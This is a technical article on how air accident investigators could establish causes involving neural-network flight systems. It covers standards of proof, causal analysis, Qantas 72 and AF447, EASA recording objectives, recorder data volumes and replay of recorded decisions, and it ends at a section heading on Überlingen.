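The ATSB's standard of proof for existence and influence is "probable", which it defines as a likelihood of 66% or more. It first used 75%, then adopted the current figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It places this standard between the civil courts' "balance of probabilities" (more than 50%) and the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt". The test for importance has no percentage, and investigators write a justification instead.

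Investigators rarely calculate these likelihoods. For each key finding, they fill in a table that lists every relevant piece of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. A general belief about what usually happens is not enough. According to the ATSB, many experts may have thought it likely that poor teamwork between the pilots contributed to a fatal crash near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005. But investigators had no cockpit voice recording, and the agency did not make that finding. Similarly, knowing only that a network often fails at dusk is not enough to find that its failure contributed to a particular accident.

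### Judging each link or the whole chain

Under the ATSB's definition, a factor can count as contributing without connecting directly to the accident, as long as another contributing factor would probably not have existed without it. In the agency's example, a shift roster tires a ship's first mate, who then makes a mistake, and the ship runs aground. Investigators judge whether the roster led to the fatigue, then whether the fatigue led to the mistake. If each link is 67% likely, the probability that the roster led to the mistake may be only 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%.

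The ATSB would count the roster as a contributing factor. The roster would fail a "more likely than not" test applied to the whole chain, which is the test courts use to judge causes and, according to the ATSB, the one the NTSB uses to determine probable cause. The ATSB defends its approach by arguing that the findings most useful for prevention are often far from the accident and hard to connect to it. For example, changing a roster protects more ships than correcting one tired officer, because it helps every crew that works under it.

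This approach brought the agency into conflict with Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), after the Lockhart River crash. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that CASA objected to the ATSB's model and its standard of proof. CASA's chief executive rejected the idea that the regulator had "caused the errors on the flight deck". The ATSB replied that it had instead claimed that weaknesses in CASA's oversight had helped the airline's safety problems go unnoticed, and that those problems had led to the crew's actions through several further steps. CASA answered that such distinctions would always be lost in a press release. That objection was reasonable, and the authority that approved a landing network would probably make the same complaint if investigators listed its approval as a contributing factor.

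Other analysts who assess each causal link separately use different standards of proof. Andrew Hopkins accepts "more likely than not" for each link and has traced accidents in several industries to management and regulation, though Hopkins concedes that such factors are causes only in a fairly weak sense. Peter Ladkin requires near certainty, and so identifies few organisational factors.

### The counterfactual test and Why-Because Analysis

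Most of these methods rely on a counterfactual test, in which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. It is simple and usually works, but taken literally it lets in factors that have nothing to do with the accident. Suppose a crew takes off in a 25-knot crosswind although their airline's limit is 20, and the aircraft hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. If the crew had obeyed the limit, they would not have hit anything. The ATSB excludes the crosswind decision because it has no meaningful relationship to the collision, but that judgement does not come from the test itself.

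Ladkin, a computer scientist, built Why-Because Analysis around the counterfactual test. The analyst starts with the accident, writes down the factors that directly led to it, and does the same for each of those factors until there is no reason to go further. The result is a graph of facts joined by arrows. The analyst may draw an arrow from A to B only if B would not have happened without A, in circumstances otherwise as close as possible to the real ones.

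The analyst also checks for completeness by asking whether all the factors with arrows to B would together have made B inevitable. In the landing accident, the network's wrong position turned the aircraft only because the autopilot was engaged and the crew left it engaged. A graph that omits either condition fails the check.

A learned system makes the counterfactual harder to state. "If the network had not misidentified the edge line" could mean that the runway had no edge line, or that the developer had trained the network on a larger number of narrow runways. The first is about the image and the second about the developer's work, and the answers could differ. Investigators have to specify which change they mean before they look for evidence.

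### Two sensors that each trigger a command

The counterfactual test can also leave out factors that plainly mattered. In the usual example, two huntsmen fire at the same moment and each fatally wounds a third person. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so neither shot passes the test. The ATSB notes that this is mainly a problem for lawyers who have to assign responsibility, but investigators can meet it too, because aircraft carry duplicate sensors.

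Imagine a flight-control computer that pushes the nose down if either of two sensors, A or B, reports that the wings are close to stalling. Both sensors ice up in the same cloud and send false warnings. Write 1 for a warning and 0 for none, and let *C* be the nose-down command. The computer's rule is

*C* = max(*A*, *B*)

and on this flight *A* = 1, *B* = 1 and *C* = 1. If sensor A had worked, *C* would have been max(0, 1) = 1. If sensor B had worked, *C* would have been max(1, 0) = 1. Removing either warning changes nothing, so under the counterfactual test neither sensor caused the command.

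Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl, known for work on causal reasoning, proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2005 that handles such cases. The analyst describes the situation with variables and equations, like the rule above. A variable's value is a cause of the outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The value and the outcome both really occurred.
2. The analyst can set some other variables so that changing this value changes the outcome. With the value left as it really was, the outcome must still occur under that setting, and also when the analyst returns any of the other variables to their real values.
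3. No smaller part of the proposed cause would do.

To test sensor A, an investigator sets *B* to 0. *C* then depends only on *A*, and is 1 with the false warning and 0 without it. With *A* = 1, the command also occurs if *B* goes back to its real value of 1. Sensor A's warning is therefore a cause, and by the same steps so is sensor B's.

Halpern simplified the definition in 2015 so that the analyst may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. With *B* held at 1, changing *A* has no effect, so *A*'s warning is not a cause by itself. Changing both warnings to 0 cancels the command, and changing either one alone does not, so the pair is the cause and each warning is part of it. Investigators would name both sensors in a report under either version of the definition.

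The answer depends on the computer's logic as well as on the recorded values. Suppose the computer reads sensor A first and consults B only if A gives no warning. Let *D* be 1 if the computer consults B and receives a warning. On this flight *D* = 0, because A gave a warning. If sensor A had worked and given no warning, the computer would have consulted B and pushed the nose down anyway, so A again fails the simple counterfactual test. But if the analyst holds *D* at its real value of 0 and removes A's warning, the computer does not push the nose down. A is therefore a cause by itself, and B, which the computer never consulted, is not. The flight recorder would show the same two warnings in both designs.

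An engineer can read the logic that conventional software uses to combine the cues in an image. Nobody has written equations for a neural network in terms of edge lines and centrelines, so investigators would have to find out by experiment how it combines those cues.

Naming both sensors as causes also affects the recommendations. Investigators who applied the counterfactual test mechanically could rule out both, and repairing only one would leave the aircraft just as exposed to a false warning in the same cloud. The ice counts as a cause even under this simple test, since without it neither sensor would have given a false warning. The ATSB partly addresses the problem in its guidance, which states that when two explanations are compatible, both may have had an influence.

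### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but most people who were not strapped in were thrown against the ceiling. The dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011).

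The aircraft had three units that measured airspeed, attitude and angle of attack, which is the angle at which air meets the wing. Two minutes before the dive, one unit began sending false values in short spikes. The flight-control computers normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2 and checked them against unit 3. If the angle from unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead of the new data. This protected the aircraft from a single spike, but not from repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A true angle of 2° and a false one of 50° average 26°, which the computers would treat as a sign of an imminent stall.

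The ATSB could explain this link thoroughly because engineers could examine the algorithm. It could also compare the dive with other cases. The same kind of unit had produced spikes on a Qantas A330 in 2006 and did so again in December 2008, and neither aircraft dived. The smaller Airbus A320 processed the angles differently, so the fault would not have affected its controls in this way. The spikes were therefore necessary but not sufficient for the dive, which resulted from their combination with the algorithm.

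Investigators learned less about what caused the spikes. They concluded that the fault was almost certainly in one unit's processor module, which sent out some values labelled as the wrong quantity. They never established the exact mechanism or the component responsible. The ATSB considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature or vibration, and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely or very unlikely to have triggered the fault. It could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. Testing the two affected units at a suitable facility was not feasible.

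Showing that something influenced an accident takes more than a coincidence. All three known cases occurred within 760 kilometres of one another, in a region with a powerful naval radio station, so the station came under suspicion. But its signals at those places were thousands of times weaker than the equipment could tolerate, and the ATSB judged it very unlikely that they had played a part.

The ATSB words its conclusions according to the strength of the evidence. It states without qualification that the dive resulted from a "design limitation" in the flight-control software combined with a failure in one of the three units. It writes that mislabelled data "probably" produced each spike, and that a single, rare type of event "probably" triggered the failure in hardware with a marginal weakness. It says it could not determine the exact mechanism.

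The finding about the software was enough for Airbus to redesign the algorithm, after which the ATSB was confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. But without knowing the mechanism behind the unit's fault, the manufacturer had little scope to prevent it, and instead improved the unit's ability to detect it.

The comparison with a neural network is limited because, on flight 72, the part that investigators could not fully explain fed into software that they could read, and changing that software removed the danger. If a network's output moved the controls directly, with no readable software in between to correct, investigators who could not fully explain that output would have less to recommend.

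### The landing accident link by link

The invented landing lies between these two situations, because the network's output passed through a conventional autopilot. Working backwards from the runway excursion, investigators would need to prove the following links:

| Link | What investigators have to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Touching down at the edge led to the excursion | An aircraft on the centreline would have stayed on the runway | Tyre marks, recorded track |
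| The turn to the right led to the touchdown at the edge | Wind or a pilot's input did not push the aircraft there | Recorded control inputs and surface positions, weather data |
| The wrong position led to the turn | With a correct position, the autopilot would have held the centreline | Autopilot code and recorded modes, simulation |
| The edge line led to the wrong position | Without that line, the network would have given roughly the right position | Camera frames, the exact network that flew, checks of the camera and computer |
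| Gaps in the training data led the network to confuse the lines | With more narrow runways in training, it would not have confused them | Training records, comparison networks |
| Gaps in the approval tests let the network into service on such runways | Wider tests would have exposed the weakness, and the authority would have acted on it | Approval file, the authority's past decisions |

Investigators can examine the three links nearest the accident by ordinary methods, and the evidence could make them almost certain. The link from the edge line to the wrong position is much harder to establish. Investigators first have to exclude other explanations, such as a misaligned camera or a fault in the aircraft's computer that corrupted the network's calculations, as the processor fault corrupted data on flight 72. They might then erase the edge line from the images and run the network again. If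 the error remains, the edge line may still have been a cause, because a mown strip beside the runway might be enough to produce the error by itself, as either iced sensor was enough to trigger the dive command. Investigators would therefore have to remove the cues together as well as one at a time. A score for how much each part of the image influenced the output could suggest which cues to try.

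To show that the training data led to the weakness, investigators need to know how a differently trained network would have behaved. The developer could train ten new networks on the original images and ten more on those images plus many of narrow runways. The test needs several of each because training usually involves random choices, so two networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes. If nine of the first ten confuse the lines and only one of the second ten does, the lack of narrow runways in the original images probably led to the weakness. If four of each do, the test doesn't support that conclusion.

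To count the system's approval as a cause, investigators would have to show that wider tests would have revealed the problem and that the authority would then have refused or restricted the system. On the second point, they could look at what the authority did when other applicants reported similar weaknesses.

Suppose investigators judge the training link and the edge-line link each 70% likely, and the three links nearest the accident each 99% likely. If nothing else connects the training data to the accident, the likelihood that better data would have prevented it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 48%. The ATSB could list the training data as a contributing factor, because each link is more than 66% likely. An agency that required the whole chain to be more likely than not would have to leave it out or describe it in weaker terms.

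If investigators cannot prove the edge-line link at all, they can still find that the autopilot followed a wrong position with nothing to check it against. They could recommend comparing that position with the satellite position, if they can show that an accurate enough one was available that evening. But they would have no basis for telling the manufacturer which images to add to the training data.

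## What would have to be recorded

Investigators need the camera frames to test whether the runway's edge line led to the wrong position, and they cannot recover frames that the aircraft did not store. EASA has outlined what it expects manufacturers to record, and researchers and standards bodies have also made proposals. The main difficulty is volume, because a camera produces tens of thousands of times more data than a typical flight recorder stores.

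### What the recorders of Air France flight 447 left out

Investigators have already had to work around missing data from a cockpit system that advises pilots. When Air France flight 447 met ice crystals over the Atlantic in June 2009, its speed sensors gave false readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The A330's flight director shows pilots which way to steer with two crossbars. These vanished and returned several times, so the BEA had to consider, without complete data from the flight director, whether the bars had encouraged the pilot to keep pulling.

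The flight data recorder did not store the position of the flight director's crossbars. It stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display but not on the right-hand one, in front of the pilot flying. The BEA therefore had to calculate what the flight director would have shown. Its final report lists the flight director's indications among the things that may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate.

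In 2011, the BEA recommended that EASA and the FAA make it mandatory to record the crossbars and the flight parameters on the right-hand display. It also asked ICAO to require an image recorder covering the whole instrument panel, with very strict confidentiality rules for anyone reading out the images.

The calculation was possible because a conventional flight director computes its commands from quantities such as altitude and vertical speed, which the recorder stored. Nobody could do the same for the landing network, because the camera images cannot be reconstructed from the other recorded parameters.

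### What EASA expects manufacturers to record

EASA covers recording mainly in objective EXP-09 of Issue 02, under which the applicant should provide the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain, afterwards, how the system behaved and interacted with its user. EASA describes three uses for this data. Airlines can check that their crews are using the system safely. Manufacturers can check that it performs in service as they expected, for example by looking for inputs that have drifted from the conditions assumed at approval. Safety investigators can reconstruct the events before an accident. Only the investigators need crash-protected memory, because airlines and manufacturers mostly collect data from aircraft that land normally.

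EASA suggests five ways of meeting the objective, which it calls anticipated means of compliance:

- EXP-09-1: Recording starts automatically, no later than the system itself, and continues for as long as the system operates.
- EXP-09-2: For airlines and manufacturers, the data should be enough to detect departures from expected behaviour and to establish their nature, time and severity. It should show the inputs and outputs during each departure and, as far as possible, before it, and reveal trends over longer periods.
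- EXP-09-3: The same users should get complete and timely access, along with the tools and documents that turn the data into something a person can analyse.
- EXP-09-4: For investigators, the data should be enough to reconstruct accurately the sequence of inputs and outputs, to identify when communication or cooperation between the system and the crew got worse, and to identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident.
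- EXP-09-5: An airborne system should have a crashworthy memory that keeps data for long periods without power. The manufacturer should also provide the means to find the memory, read it when damaged and convert its contents into a readable form.

Recorders may need to keep their data for years without power. The recorders of flight 447 lay on the ocean floor for almost two years before a search team recovered them, and the BEA could still read them.

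Even ordinary flight recorders store raw numbers that can't be interpreted without a guide to the format, so readable data is hard to guarantee. Ireland's air accident investigators, the AAIU (2025), made a safety recommendation to EASA about this. EASA replied in January 2026 that it knew the problem well and had addressed it while preparing a rule proposal in 2019. For the landing network, a similar guide would include the order in which pixels are stored and any processing of the images before they reach the network.

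Under EXP-09-4, investigators should get the "chronological sequence of inputs to and outputs from" the system. EASA does not ask for activations or specify where along the path from camera to network a manufacturer should record the inputs. Suppose the landing system crops and brightens each frame before the network reads it. Investigators who have only the original frames must trust the manufacturer's account of the processing, and if they have only the processed frames, they cannot check whether the processing removed something important. Storing the original frames and the exact version of the processing software would solve the problem if the software gives the same result every time.

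Under a separate objective, EXP-08, the applicant should record the output of the systems that monitor inputs, outputs and confidence, including their alarms. For this, EASA refers to EXP-09-2, which covers data for airlines and manufacturers. Read literally, that reference would let a manufacturer store the alarms in memory that would not survive a crash. EXP-09-4 probably covers the alarms too, because they help to identify unexpected behaviour, but a direct reference would remove the doubt. EXP-08 also covers the result of comparing the confidence figure with its limit, but does not mention the figure itself. An investigator would want both, because confidence that fell slowly towards the limit suggests a different problem from confidence that stayed high throughout.

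Newer EASA documents seem to keep this approach. The agency's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 lists further learning techniques and more autonomous systems among the additions, but nothing on recording. EASA told Halldale that under NPA 2025-07, the first set of proposed rules, organisations will have to detect deviations and keep traceable records to support oversight, investigations and safety improvement. Naming investigations as a purpose could carry more weight in a rule than in Issue 02. But "traceable records" could mean documents about training and maintenance as well as flight data.

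### Five levels of recording and their size

The size of a recording is the number of bytes in each sample, times the samples per second, times the duration. Flight data recorders keep the last 25 hours, or 90,000 seconds. A recorder that stores 1,024 words of 12 bits every second writes 1,536 bytes a second, which comes to

1,536 × 90,000 = 138,240,000 bytes, or about 138 MB.

Some learned systems would add almost nothing to the recorded data. A small collision-avoidance network might take six inputs: the distance to another aircraft, two angles, two speeds and its own previous advisory. Stored once a second as four-byte numbers, these inputs would take up about 2 MB over 25 hours (24 bytes × 90,000 seconds), so a manufacturer would have little excuse for leaving them out.

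For the landing network, the amount depends heavily on the level of recording. Each level in this table adds to the data above it:

| What the aircraft stores | Size over 25 hours | What investigators could learn about the landing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 7 MB | When the 12-metre error began and whether it changed |
| Confidence and monitor alarms | 16 MB in total | Whether the system gave any sign of trouble |
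| Full inputs | 11 TB | What the camera delivered, such as a smeared or badly lit image |
| Model version and carried-over memory | 11 TB | Whether the same network gives the same error again, and which changes to the image remove it |
| All activations | 80 TB more | Where the calculation went wrong if the computer was faulty |

At the lowest level, the aircraft stores one four-byte position 20 times a second. Investigators could compare these positions with the satellite track to see whether the error was there from the first frame or appeared at a particular point on the approach. They would no longer have to infer the reported position from the autopilot's steering. Adding a four-byte confidence figure and one byte for the alarms brings the rate to 180 bytes a second, still small enough for an existing recorder. From the added data, investigators would know whether to ask why the crew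 or the autopilot ignored a warning.

Recording the images greatly increases the storage needed. One frame is 6,220,800 bytes, so the camera produces about 124 MB a second and 11.2 TB over 25 hours. EXP-09-1 reduces this total because it requires recording only while the system operates. A regional turboprop might make 20 landings in 25 hours of flying. If the network runs for the last three minutes of each approach, the recorder has to hold an hour of images, or about 448 GB. Lossless compression often halves that.

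Ordinary video compression saves far more space, but it changes the pixels. A network might give a slightly or very different output on the altered frames, and investigators could not tell whether the difference came from the compression. A manufacturer could avoid this by compressing every frame before the network processes it, and training the network on images compressed in the same way. The recording would then match the network's input exactly. At 10 million bits a second, an hour of this video takes up 4.5 GB. But compression may blur the faint markings the network needs at dusk, so the developer would have to show that accuracy did not suffer.

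With only the images, investigators can look for a dirty lens or a missing centreline. To run the network on the images again, they also need the version that flew. If the manufacturer keeps a copy of every version, the aircraft only has to record a short identifier. The copy must be of the network as installed on the aircraft's computer, because engineers often round a network's weights to save memory before installing it, and the rounded network can behave differently from the original.

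Activations are by far the largest item. A network with 11 million activations per frame, each four bytes long, would produce 880 MB a second, or about 79 TB over 25 hours. Eleven million is a modest assumption for images of this size, since a single early layer could produce more than that.

### When the inputs and weights are enough

Stored activations are usually redundant because anyone with the same inputs and weights can calculate them again. Let *x*ₜ be the image at step *t*, *w* the weights and *h*ₜ all the activations at that step, including any memory the network passes on. Then

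*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁, *w*)

where *F* is the network's fixed calculation. Investigators who know *w*, the memory at the start and every image after that can work out *h*₁, use it to work out *h*₂, and so on to the accident. If the network has no memory, each frame can be calculated by itself.

The investigators might be wrong about any of the quantities on the right side of the formula, or about the calculation itself.

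Investigators may not know what the system's memory held at the point where their replay starts. Suppose the landing system smooths its position estimate by adding nine-tenths of the previous estimate to one-tenth of the position it measures in the current frame. If the previous estimate was 12 metres and the current frame gives 0, the system reports 10.8 metres. Investigators who run that frame with an empty memory get 0 and might conclude that the network was working. The influence of the starting value fades here, falling to about one per cent after 44 frames, or 2.2 seconds, but training can produce a memory that keeps information for minutes.

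The recorder doesn't need to store the network's memory at every step, because investigators can calculate it from an earlier copy. If the memory consists of 1,000 four-byte numbers, saving it once a minute for 25 hours takes 6 MB. The recorder should save copies regularly because it overwrites its oldest data, including the beginning of the flight.

The aircraft's computer may also have done the calculation wrong. The unit described earlier had a sum of 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.7. If a memory chip fault flips the sign of the first weight, the sum becomes −0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1, and the activation drops to zero. A working computer in a laboratory will still give 0.7. The processor fault on Qantas flight 72 was similar.

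Recorded outputs can expose such a fault, because a laboratory run that gives 0.3 metres would not match a recorded value of 12 metres. Locating the fault takes more data. Checksums would help. A checksum is a short number calculated from a large block of data, and it almost always changes if any part of the block does. Regular checksums of the weights would detect the flipped sign, and checksums of each layer's activations would show where the flight and laboratory calculations first differed. For a network with 50 layers, four-byte checksums of the activations would take 4,000 bytes a second, or 360 MB over 25 hours, compared with 79 TB for the activations themselves.

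Checksums of activations work only if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, which it often isn't. Computers store most fractions and large numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001 and rounds it. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Processors that split the work among many parallel units may add the numbers in a different order each time. The differences are normally tiny, but now and then one may push a result across a threshold. A manufacturer can force a fixed order, though this usually slows the computation. Otherwise, investigators who re-run a recorded decision should expect small mismatches and would have trouble telling them from a small fault.

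The weights themselves may change if the network learns in flight. NASA tested a modified F-15 fighter whose flight-control networks adjusted themselves to help the aircraft cope with damage. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights in which engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft with the adaptation on and off. The adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the pilots tended to over-control in roll.

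Bosworth and Williams-Hayes judged the adaptation by the aircraft's motion, such as how well it kept roll and pitch separate and followed an onboard model's target response. They also compared the flights with simulations to find out why the results were mixed. They could repeat a manoeuvre and choose when the failure occurred. After a crash, investigators would have only one flight, and the network's final weights might exist only in the wreckage. Investigators would need either the weights at the start of the recording and everything the learning procedure used afterwards, or frequent copies of the weights.

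EASA told Halldale that, for now, it will not permit systems in certified environments to learn during operation. Developers will have to train each new version on the ground and introduce it through a documented change process. This is one of the most valuable parts of the proposed rules for an investigator, because a version number then identifies every weight in the network.

### Recorders for aircraft, robots and cars

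Current flight recorder standards set strict requirements for protection but were not written with learned systems in mind. IEEE's *Flight recording* summarises the US rule, which sets the range, resolution and accuracy of each parameter and allows the timing of different parameters to differ by up to a second. The landing network processes 20 frames a second, so investigators could not be sure which frame led to a given steering command unless the system timestamped its own data more precisely.

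Sampling rates have caused trouble before. Grossi writes that the NTSB asked for recorders to sample each parameter often enough to give a "complete and unambiguous time history" and to stay accurate over the parameter's whole range. In 2005 the FAA proposed faster sampling for some parameters. A recorder that stored the landing network's position estimate once a second would keep only one output in 20, and could miss a half-second error that pushed the aircraft sideways.

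Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also led the work on IEEE 7001, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, have proposed adapting the flight recorder to robots. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) they argue that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant parts of its internal status. In 2022, they and colleagues published *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely stores sensor data, the robot's movements and its control decisions, so that investigators can work out what happened. The draft is for robots that interact with people, such as care or companion robots, and the researchers offered it for discussion.

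A robot's control program may make identifiable decisions, such as "stop because a person is near". The landing network outputs only a position, so a record of its decisions would hold the same few bytes as the lowest recording level. The requirement to store sensor data alongside the decisions would help an investigator more, since it amounts to recording the inputs.

In *The Smart Black Box* (2020), Yu Yao and Ella Atkins address the problem of data volume for road vehicles. Their recorder holds recent data in temporary buffers and estimates the value of each. It compresses the more valuable frames less, and when storage runs out it discards the least valuable buffers instead of the oldest. Yao and Atkins tested it on simulated traffic against a recorder that overwrites its oldest data. They also checked how well neural networks performed on images stored at different levels of compression.

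Such a system would greatly reduce the storage needed for the landing camera's images, but it has to detect important events as they happen. In a car, hard braking signals that something unusual is happening. The landing network's error was present from the first frame and the approach looked smooth, so a recorder might have rated those images as ordinary and compressed them heavily. In aviation it would be safer to keep the last few minutes in full, whatever their estimated value, and use the estimate to decide how much to compress everything older.

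### General logging standards and the EU AI Act

Standards bodies are also writing rules for AI systems in general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of standard 24970, covers event logging in AI systems. National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft groups the triggers for a log entry under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests, suspected attacks, inputs from outside the system's domain and manual interventions.

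Unlike a flight recording, a log of events is not continuous. If the landing system's monitors raised no alarm on the night of the accident, a log that relied on them might contain nothing about the error. But a log can cover months of flying and reveal that the same aircraft had triggered alarms on other narrow runways, so the two can complement each other. According to the introduction to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the answer may change over time. This is a reason to record inputs, because investigators can use them to calculate quantities that nobody thought to store.

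The format is also an open question. The German engineering association VDE describes AI logging components that can be software, hardware or both, with no fixed data format. This suits a standard that has to cover settings as different as hospitals and factories, but an investigation agency would have to learn a new format for each manufacturer unless aviation has a common one.

In the EU, Article 12 of the AI Act also requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to AAI Institute's *Record keeping*, the Act does not specify which data to record; that depends on the system's risk assessment and purpose. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use.

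CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard from May 2026, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the version in operation matched the one on the market and that the system stayed within its intended purpose. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider should keep the logs until people can identify the harm and establish its cause. The landing network could pass both checks, since the approved version was operating on a runway of an approved width. Its logs would then meet the definition without explaining the 12 metres.

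Most of the Act's requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes detailed rules on AI used as a safety component. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains those requirements, including the logging duty in Article 12. A manufacturer of a landing system would therefore meet that duty as an aviation rule, which EASA can adapt to cover crash protection and investigators' needs.

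EASA has not finished that work. The proposed rules exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone pilots' website 120magl. EASA would have to extend the recording rules before it lifted that exclusion, because accidents involving those systems would do the most harm.

### Objections on cost, survival and privacy

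Airlines and manufacturers can reasonably object to the cost. According to Grossi, the FAA cited cost for decades when it turned down requests for better recorders, and even when it agreed in 1997 to record more of the crew's control inputs, it gave airlines more time than the NTSB wanted and refused an urgent refit of the Boeing 737. ISO/IEC also warns that logging adds complexity to an AI system and can reduce its performance.

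The cost of recording depends on what is recorded. The landing network's outputs, confidence and alarms take up 16 MB, about an eighth of what a 138 MB recorder holds, so storing them costs almost nothing, though engineers still have to connect and test the system. Recording full images costs more, but most of the past arguments were about refitting aircraft already in service. A new learned system needs new wiring and approval anyway, so adding a recorder then should cost much less than adding one later. EASA notes that the AI system need not do the recording itself, and that sending the data to a dedicated recorder is often preferable because this protects performance.

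A larger memory would also have to survive a crash. Current standards require recorders to withstand severe impact, fire and deep water, and a memory large enough for 25 hours of images would be harder to protect than one that holds 138 MB. Recorders can lose electrical power before impact, which has hampered several investigations, including that of Swissair flight 111.

Only part of the data needs the strongest protection. The crash-protected unit could keep the last ten minutes of the landing camera's images, about 75 GB uncompressed, while an ordinary memory holds the rest. After a runway excursion like the one in the invented example, the ordinary memory would probably survive too. Grossi describes a proposal for handling power failures that US and Canadian investigators made after the Swissair crash. It called for a separate power supply to keep the voice recorder running for ten minutes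 and, on new aircraft, two combined recorders, one near the cockpit and one near the tail. The Embraer 170 was the first aircraft to carry such a pair. A separate supply for the recorder would not be enough for the landing network, because the camera and its computer also need power to produce data. But if they lose power, the network stops steering the aircraft, and investigators at least know when that happened.

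Data streamed to the ground does not have to survive a crash, and IEEE lists streaming and recorders that detach from the aircraft among the ideas that followed difficult searches at sea. Outputs and alarms need only 1,440 bits a second, but uncompressed images need nearly a billion, which is far too much to count on during an approach. Streaming can therefore back up the outputs and alarms but not the images.

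Pilots have long worried that employers, prosecutors or journalists will misuse cockpit recordings. The NTSB asked for a crash-protected recorder that would store two hours of colour images of the entire cockpit, but the FAA left it out of its 2005 proposal. Learned systems could revive this dispute. Under EXP-09-4, EASA suggests that reconstructing how a crew worked with an AI system may require recording more of the crew's conversations, or images of what they do at their workstations.

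The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that pilots' operational data needs protection from commercial exploitation and punitive use, and that others should use it only with the pilots' collective consent. The association also wants AI systems' workings to be open to scrutiny after a failure, and says "black box" systems that nobody can track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. That scrutiny would be hard without recordings, so the argument is mostly about who may see them and for what purpose.

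Recording the landing network's inputs avoids much of the conflict over crew privacy, because its camera points at the runway and doesn't show what the pilots do in the cockpit. Investigators can ask for all of those inputs without asking for a camera on the crew. Privacy is harder to protect with an assistant that talks to the pilots, since their words are its input. Recording those words would be like recording the cockpit voice track, which EU law already protects, and the confidentiality rules that the BEA asked for alongside its image recorder would be a reasonable model. The airline and the manufacturer would still want the same conversations to improve the system. A separate store for investigators, with its own access rules, would keep investigation separate from system improvement, although EASA does not forbid combining the two uses in one recorder.

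## Re-running the recorded decision

If the turboprop in the invented accident had carried a recorder that kept every camera frame, the network's outputs and the software's version number, investigators could run the same network on the same frames and see whether it gave 12 metres again. This is called replay, and they could repeat it as often as they liked, changing one thing each time. Investigators have done this with conventional collision-avoidance systems for more than 20 years.

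### From the recorder to the first result

The work has five steps:

1. Confirm the version. Investigators copy the memory of the landing computer and calculate a checksum of the weights. They compare it with the checksum in the approval file, and check that the version number on the recorder agrees.
2. Rebuild the inputs. They put the frames in order, apply the same cropping and brightening as the aircraft did, and load whatever memory the network carried at the start.
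3. Run the network without any changes.
4. Compare each new output with the recorded one.
5. Change one factor, leave everything else alone, and run the network again.

The last three minutes of the approach contain 3,600 frames, so investigators have 3,600 recorded outputs to compare with replayed ones. They need to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept, because the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the last digits of the result. They can measure this variation by replaying the unchanged frames 100 times. If the replays never differ from one another by more than a millimetre, and a recorded output is 40 centimetres away from the replayed one, rounding is not a plausible explanation.

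Some networks avoid the problem because they use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the storage. Engineers often convert a network's calculations to whole numbers to make it smaller and faster. Recent work on repeatability has mostly concerned language models. Their servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the arithmetic, so identical requests may get different answers. Results are easier to repeat on an aircraft computer that processes one frame at a time, because the group size doesn't change.

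If all 3,600 outputs match, the error came from this network and these images, not from a passing computer fault on the evening of the accident, which a laboratory computer would not reproduce. A match doesn't show that the images were accurate, because a misaligned camera would have given both runs the same misleading frames. It also doesn't rule out a design fault in the processor that affects every unit of that type, so investigators should repeat the run on a different kind of computer. They should also try the previous release of the network. If it gives 12 metres too, the outputs alone cannot confirm which version flew.

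A mismatch is also evidence, and its pattern suggests where to look:

| How the replayed outputs compare with the recorded ones | What investigators would check |
|---|---|
| They differ from the first frame to the last | Wrong version, corrupted weights or wrong image processing |
| They differ in one frame or a short burst | A passing fault in the aircraft's processor or memory |
| They agree if shifted by four frames | A delay of 0.2 seconds, or wrong timestamps |
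| They differ only in the first few seconds | Missing memory at the start of the replay |
| They vary while the recorded value stays fixed | A frozen output or a recorder fault |

For example, the approved weights might give 0.3 metres on the accident frames while the weights copied from the wreckage give 12 metres. Investigators would then ask how the weights became corrupted and why the aircraft's checks missed the corruption. The developer's choice of training images would no longer be a likely cause.

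### Überlingen and the replay of collision warnings

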